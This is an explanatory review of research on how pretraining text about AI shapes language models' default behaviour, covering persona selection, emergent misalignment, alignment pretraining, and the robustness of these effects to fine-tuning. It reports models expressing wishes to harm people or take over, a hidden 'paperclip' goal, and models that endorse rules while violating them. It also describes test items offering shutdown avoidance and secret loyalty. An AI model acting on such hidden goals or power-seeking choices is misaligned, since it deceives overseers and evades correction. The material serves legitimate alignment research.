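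Developers have to decide on safeguards before such trials can answer these questions. Many commit to stronger safeguards when a model reaches a set threshold for hazardous capabilities, and some have acted before they could show that a model had crossed one. As O'Brien and colleagues report, Anthropic strengthened protections for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain or make such weapons. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution. Neither decision shows how much the models would have helped in practice.

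A threshold also can't show how much of a hazardous capability came from pretraining. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling such capabilities, has High and Critical levels for cybersecurity. A rating at either level describes the finished system, including the effects of post-training and its ability to use tools. Pretraining probably supplied much of the underlying knowledge of software, but reinforcement learning can make a skill reliable that a base model shows only occasionally. Filtering would also be harder for cybersecurity than for biological threats, because breaking into a program uses much of the same knowledge as writing and repairing one.

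## How pretraining data shapes default behaviour, and what survives later training

Filtering a dangerous subject out of the training text limits what a model knows. Developers can also change what that text says about AI systems, hoping to change what a model does by default. Whether this works depends on how post-training turns a text predictor into an assistant and how much of the predictor's behaviour remains afterwards.

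### One model, many characters

Predicting what people say requires tracking what each of them wants, as in Branwen's dinner-party example. Jacob Andreas argued in 2022 that language models therefore learn to model agents. In the same year, the essay "Simulators", by the pseudonymous janus, compared a language model to a simulator that can run many characters without being any one of them.

Three Anthropic researchers, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns during pretraining to simulate a wide range of characters, or personas, including real people, fictional characters, and real and imaginary AI systems. They propose that post-training then selects and adjusts one of these, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished system behaves.

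A base model can already write an assistant's replies. If it is given a transcript in which someone asks a helpful assistant a question, the most likely continuation is a reply, so the model writes one. One early system put fourteen sample conversations before each request to make the replies more helpful. Post-training makes such samples unnecessary by changing how the model writes the assistant character.

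If this is right, the alignment prior depends on which characters in the training text resemble an AI assistant. For example, Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants, and began its private reasoning for it with an unfinished sentence about not revealing its secret goal. The model completed the sentence with "making paperclips", a stock example from writing about AI takeover. Post-training seems unlikely to have rewarded that particular goal, so it probably came from the pretraining text.

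### Why narrow training can change behaviour broadly

In 2025, Betley and others trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. In conversations unrelated to programming, the model then expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

The persona account explains it by treating each training example as evidence about the Assistant's character. The relevant question is what sort of character would give this response to this request. In terms of odds,

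$$\frac{P(\text{malicious}\mid\text{example})}{P(\text{well-meaning}\mid\text{example})} = \frac{P(\text{example}\mid\text{malicious})}{P(\text{example}\mid\text{well-meaning})}\times\frac{P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{well-meaning})}$$

Suppose the Assistant starts with a 1% chance of being malicious, and a malicious programmer is 50 times as likely as a well-meaning one to insert a security hole unasked. One example of such an insertion raises the chance to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. Real training adjusts parameters gradually and uses far more examples, so the calculation shows only the direction of the change.

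The same reasoning predicts a remedy. If the user explicitly asks for insecure code, a well-meaning programmer might also write it, so the example is no longer evidence of malice. Training on the same code with such a request in the prompt, which researchers call inoculation prompting, does prevent the broad misalignment. This is good evidence for the account because only the request changes.

A model trained to use archaic names for birds also gave the number of US states as 38, as if the Assistant lived in the nineteenth century. Another model was trained on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had never trained on a German reply. Descriptions of an AI system can therefore change a model's behaviour without any demonstration, so the way web pages portray AI might matter.

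Sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually work on its post-trained version. Some of the features they find are active on text in which people flatter or keep secrets, and strengthening these features makes the Assistant do the same. This suggests that the Assistant shares much of its internal machinery with the characters in ordinary text, though the same would be true if post-training were too brief to build anything new.

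### What the persona account leaves open

The main dispute is over how much the account explains. On one view, the model underneath has aims of its own and plays the Assistant only when that serves them. On the opposite view, the model is more like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims beyond producing plausible text. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is.

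A shorter summary, Anthropic's *persona selection model*, lists as open questions whether post-training also gives models goals that don't belong to any character, and whether the account will still hold as post-training grows longer and more intensive. Post-training did grow longer and more intensive during 2025, and most of the evidence comes from models that had relatively little reinforcement learning by current standards.

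The account can also explain almost any strange result after the fact, because someone can describe a character who would behave that way. A harder test is to change only the characters in the pretraining text and see whether behaviour changes as predicted.

### Changing what the training text says about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran this test on four models with 6.9 billion parameters. Each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The models differed in what they read about AI:

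- The baseline trained on unfiltered text.
- For the filtered model, a list of terms removed most discussion of AI, including 9.3% of the pretraining documents.
- The third model trained on unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behave badly.
- The fourth trained on unfiltered text plus the same share of documents in which AI systems behave well.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' specification or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own values. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from blog posts, interviews and textbook chapters on AI safety. The misaligned option always offered something useful for many goals, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown.

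For 2,671 of the questions, the team generated thousands of matching documents, such as news articles, research papers and film summaries. On average, about 2,800 documents per question described an AI choosing the aligned option and a similar number described the misaligned one. The other 1,503 questions had no matching documents, so they test whether the effect extends beyond the situations described. These are the percentages of misaligned choices:

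| Pretraining text | Base model, matched questions | Base model, other questions | After post-training, matched | After post-training, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 | 33.5 | 31.3 |
| AI text filtered out | 30.9 | 21.7 | 27.7 | 23.1 |
| Misaligned examples added | 50.8 | 40.1 | 20.9 | 14.5 |
| Aligned examples added | 9.2 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.1 |

The aligned examples had a much larger effect than the misaligned ones. They cut misaligned choices from 45% to 9% on the matched questions and from 40% to 6% on the other questions. The misaligned examples raised the rate by 6 points on the matched questions and made no difference on the others. One likely reason is that the web already contains many descriptions of dangerous AI systems and very few of AI systems choosing well when the stakes are high, so the aligned documents added something new.

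A model that chose at random would score 50%, and so would one that always picked the first option, because each question appeared in both orders. The baseline rate was close to this, so it doesn't mean that the model had a misaligned character nearly half the time. The baseline also had the strongest bias towards one position of any model in the main comparison. The 9% is easier to interpret, since a model can't get so far from 50% without a consistent preference.

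Training documents have much more effect when they closely match the test. Tice and colleagues also tried adding fiction during midtraining, including public-domain novels such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten to give the hero a cheerful and loyal AI companion. These stories had much less effect than the targeted documents. The targeted documents themselves barely changed the models' answers to a questionnaire about general personality traits such as openness and agreeableness. The models seem to have learned how an AI behaves in one family of situations rather than acquired a good character in general.

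The test also covers only a narrow kind of behaviour. Each question is a single turn in which the model predicts which of two options an AI assistant would choose. This can't show what an agent would do over a long task with tools, especially when nobody has spelled out the misaligned option. Each condition had only one training run, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

### The effect of identical post-training

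All four models then went through the same post-training, with about two million example conversations followed by preference training. In the last two columns of the table, the prompt also described each model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The model trained with aligned examples made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the baseline.

Pretraining therefore had a lasting effect, but the comparison understates what post-training can do. The safety examples in post-training mostly concerned toxic or dangerous user requests, while the test concerned deception and power-seeking by the AI itself. With the same prompt, OLMo 2, an ordinary open model of about the same size, made misaligned choices on only 7.7% of the matched questions and 3.7% of the others. Special documents are evidently not the only way to get a low rate on this test.

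Surprisingly, after post-training, the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI chose the misaligned option less often than the baseline did, 21% of the time compared with 34%. Tice and colleagues suggest that exposure to bad behaviour during pretraining may make it easier for post-training to target. They cite a 2025 study by Kenneth Li and others, who found that pretraining on toxic text gave models a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which made the toxicity easier to remove later.

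That may be the reason, but it depends on when the model reads the documents. The team also trained versions that saw the synthetic documents only during midtraining, or only in a final billion tokens of additional training. These are the rates on the matched questions:

| When the documents appeared | Synthetic tokens | Aligned examples, before and after post-training | Misaligned examples, before and after post-training |
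|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% → 9.3% | 50.8% → 20.9% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% → 13.8% | 67.2% → 42.3% |
| Final billion tokens | 0.5 billion | 0.9% → 9.4% | 73.5% → 42.6% |

When the misaligned documents were introduced late in training, the post-trained models ended up worse than the baseline. The model trained on such documents throughout also became less misaligned early in midtraining, before any post-training and while it was still being trained on them. Nobody has explained this, so it would be reckless to add misaligned text in the hope of making a model safer.

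Adding aligned documents late in pretraining works nearly as well as adding them early. Half a billion tokens added at the end produced about the same final rate as eleven times as many spread over the whole run. Developers can therefore try different documents on an existing base model without repeating its pretraining.

### Marking, rewriting and commenting on the training text

Other teams have changed text that isn't about AI. In an early example from 2023, Korbak and others built human preferences into pretraining. Their models, which had about 100 million parameters, produced less toxic text than models that had ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning.

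In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) filtered web text for safety, rewrote unsafe passages to explain the danger, added examples of refusals with moral reasons, and put a special marker in harmful text. With all four changes, the share of successful attacks on standard safety tests fell from 38.8% to 8.4%.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when these changes began. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, adding the rewritten and marked material from the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. Until the material was added, the models saw only safe text. With ordinary sampling, the base models that first saw the material after 20% or 60% of training were the safest, and the one that never saw it was the least safe.

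This agrees with Kenneth Li's result in one respect: a model trained only on safe text may be worse at avoiding harm. The best point to start adding safety material also depended on how the team used the models. One method, which checks several possible continuations as the model writes and drops those that seem likely to lead to the harm marker, worked best when the markers had been in the training data from the start. Starting earlier also means more safety material in total, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of timing from that of quantity.

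Li and colleagues used an invented world of drugs to show that models can recover unsafe facts from safe ones. They propose another approach, which cuts the training text into passages of about 100 words and inserts a short verdict after each, saying whether it was safe. An end-of-text marker follows each unsafe verdict, so the model learns to stop there. In the invented world, this cut the success rate of one attack from 31% to 8% and of the other from 43% to 2%. It also avoided the loss of useful knowledge caused by removing every harmful effect.

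They also tested the method on ordinary web text with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. With verdicts in both pretraining and post-training, the model caught 91% of unsafe responses, compared with 80% when they were only in post-training, but its warnings were correct slightly less often (95% against 98%). The gain therefore comes partly from recognising harm, which is a protective capability, and partly from a habit of acting on it.

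In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tried to put the Assistant into the pretraining text. They wrote a set of principles, called a constitution, and had another model add a first-person comment based on it to about 10% of the documents. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up about half a percent of the training text. Post-training then used answers in the same voice to connect the Assistant to the character the model had already learned.

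Here, including the comments from the start did matter. The main models had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens. On moral dilemmas unlike anything in the training data, the model trained on the comments from the start chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than one trained on them only in midtraining. With 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the gap was only about 4 points. But adding the comments only in midtraining was enough to protect against attempts to bypass safeguards, and worked slightly better than including them from the start.

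The disagreement with Tice and colleagues probably comes from differences between the tests. Tice's documents described AI systems in situations much like those in the test questions, and a model can learn the expected answer to a familiar situation late in training. Minder's dilemmas required the model to apply general principles to new cases. If this explains the disagreement, adding such documents late in training may be good enough for risks that developers can describe in advance, but less adequate for other risks.

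The character learned in pretraining also depended on matching post-training. When Minder and colleagues used ordinary answers to the same prompts in post-training, most of the advantage on the dilemmas disappeared. When they removed every post-training example that cited a particular principle, the model that had learned the principles in pretraining still cited it 21% as often as before, while an ordinary model never cited it. Pretraining therefore influenced the Assistant even without demonstrations, though most of the effect depended on them.

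### Large changes in behaviour at almost the same loss

These teams checked for side effects mainly with ordinary benchmarks, which are an indirect guide to pretraining loss. Most of the changes were small:

| Change to the training text | Effect on ordinary abilities |
|---|---|
| Documents about aligned AI (Tice and colleagues) | Average of seven benchmarks fell from 49% to between 45% and 47% |
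| Filtering, rewriting, refusals and markers (Maini and colleagues) | No reported decline |
| The same changes at different times (Sam and colleagues) | Averages between 35.6% and 37.2%, highest for the earliest start |
| Safety verdicts (Li and colleagues) | General ability preserved |
| First-person comments (Minder and colleagues) | Generally preserved, with a small drop for late insertion in the larger models |

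The 4-point drop in the first row came mostly from two tests. The model trained on aligned documents throughout fell from 66% to 55% on PIQA, the test of everyday physical knowledge, and from 85% to 74% on easy science questions. The model trained on misaligned documents throughout also fell to 54% on PIQA, so the aligned content probably didn't cause the drop. Adding any synthetic text, or changing the order of the documents, may have been enough to cause it.

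The models' behaviour varied far more than their ability. After post-training, they made misaligned choices 9% of the time if the final billion tokens had included aligned documents and 43% of the time if they had included misaligned ones. Their average benchmark scores were 47% and 49%, respectively.

A rough calculation shows why loss would barely register such a difference. Suppose that, in web text, an AI facing a serious choice takes the misaligned option 45% of the time. A model that gives this option a probability of only 9% has an excess loss at that point of

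$$0.45\ln\frac{0.45}{0.09} + 0.55\ln\frac{0.55}{0.91} \approx 0.45 \text{ nats}$$

If one token in a million settles a choice of this kind, the better-behaved model's average loss on web text is 0.00000045 nats higher, far too little for a developer to notice. Lowering that loss further would push the model weakly back towards 45%.

The calculation leaves out side effects. Filtering out 9% of the documents must raise the loss on text about AI, and a badly chosen mix could harm prediction in general. But the calculation shows that two models can have nearly the same loss and very different dispositions, so a developer can't use the loss to decide which one to release.

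An older argument in AI alignment reached a similar conclusion without experiments. It held that any reasonable pretraining objective, meaning a simple one that doesn't itself encode human values, is compatible with both aligned and unaligned models, so what matters is the data. One reply is that both outcomes can be possible without being equally likely. Any program can be rewritten in another programming language, but some programs are much easier to write in one language than another. Similarly, one objective might make aligned models far easier to obtain than another would.

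Tice's results support the first part of the argument. The rate of misaligned choices ranged from 0.9% to 73.5% across base models trained with the same objective and architecture on nearly the same text. The results don't rebut the reply, because the experiment didn't vary the objective.

### What survives further training

Pretraining data would matter even more if models tended to return to their earlier behaviour. Ji and others argued in 2025 that they do, and called the effect alignment elasticity. They treat a model as a compressed copy of all its training data, and argue that further training disturbs the copy of each dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. Tice's models were trained on 550 billion tokens before post-training and about 4 billion during its main stage, so further training would disturb what they learned in that stage nearly 140 times as much as what they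 learned before post-training.

If elasticity is strong, later training easily undoes safety training. Strong elasticity would also be a reason to teach good behaviour during pretraining, because the model would then return to safe behaviour. Ji and others reported that elasticity grew with model size and with the amount of pretraining data.

Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their post-trained models on a further 728 million tokens of harmless programming and multiple-choice data. The models mostly kept their post-training rates of misaligned choices, and the baseline did not return to its earlier 45%. This is evidence against a strong version of the claim that further training returns models to their pretrained behaviour, but the study tested only one kind of further training.

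However, all four models became broadly misaligned when the team fine-tuned them on narrowly harmful data, whether bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations. Including aligned examples in pretraining had changed one model's starting behaviour, but that model had no consistent advantage over the others after this fine-tuning. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, one of its fine-tuned versions recommended absolute censorship.

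The other methods also weakened when Minder and colleagues trained their models on 60,000 benign examples of chemistry teaching. Every model got worse at moral choices, though those that had learned their principles from the start kept their lead. The success rate of one set of harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry training brought it back to about 2%.

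Li and colleagues' verdicts still worked well after fine-tuning when the developer controlled the process. The developer could mix a few dozen original examples into a customer's data and start each answer with the marker that introduces a verdict, but anyone who downloads an open model can leave out these two measures. Without them, harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of unsafe answers from 0% to about 21%, and fine-tuning on harmful examples raised it from 7% to about 80%.

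*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence against relying on such documents. Its experiments use an invented job in which a model chooses ships for trading runs. Some models were midtrained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. The largest model had about 110 billion parameters and was midtrained on 190 million tokens of these documents.

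The team then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model trained on documents about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the model trained on documents about profit chose profit 92% of the time. So the documents did determine how the models generalised from ambiguous training, much as the persona account predicts.

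Then the team replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. Charter choices in the first model fell from 90% to 13%, and profit choices in the second from 92% to 46%. The persona account can explain this, because ambiguous examples fit both characters and so are no evidence for either. Thousands of them can therefore be outweighed by 164 examples that fit only one character. But midtraining is supposed to protect against small errors and badly designed rewards, which are common in real post-training data.

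In a separate experiment, the fine-tuning examples covered only five of the charter's seven rules. Training on documents about the charter raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter one. The gains shrank when the team removed demonstrations of those two rules from the documents and left only descriptions. This casts some doubt on whether a model could learn from descriptions alone how to behave in situations that nobody can demonstrate.

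Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. In a 26-billion-parameter model, the charter documents raised charter choices by 34 points after fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning on the same task without written reasoning. This matters because current assistants go through far more reinforcement learning than any model in the pretraining studies.

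The setting is artificial, and Baines and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies may use better methods than the published ones. They also added their documents only during midtraining, the stage where Minder and colleagues found the weakest effect on values. Nobody has run the same test on a model that learned its principles from the start of pretraining.

An evaluator who only asked these models about their values would have missed the change. In conversation, the charter model trained with 2% conflicting examples described the rules as accurately as before and endorsed them about as often, but it chose profit in most of its decisions. Some of the models trained with reinforcement learning quoted the charter in their reasoning and still chose profit.
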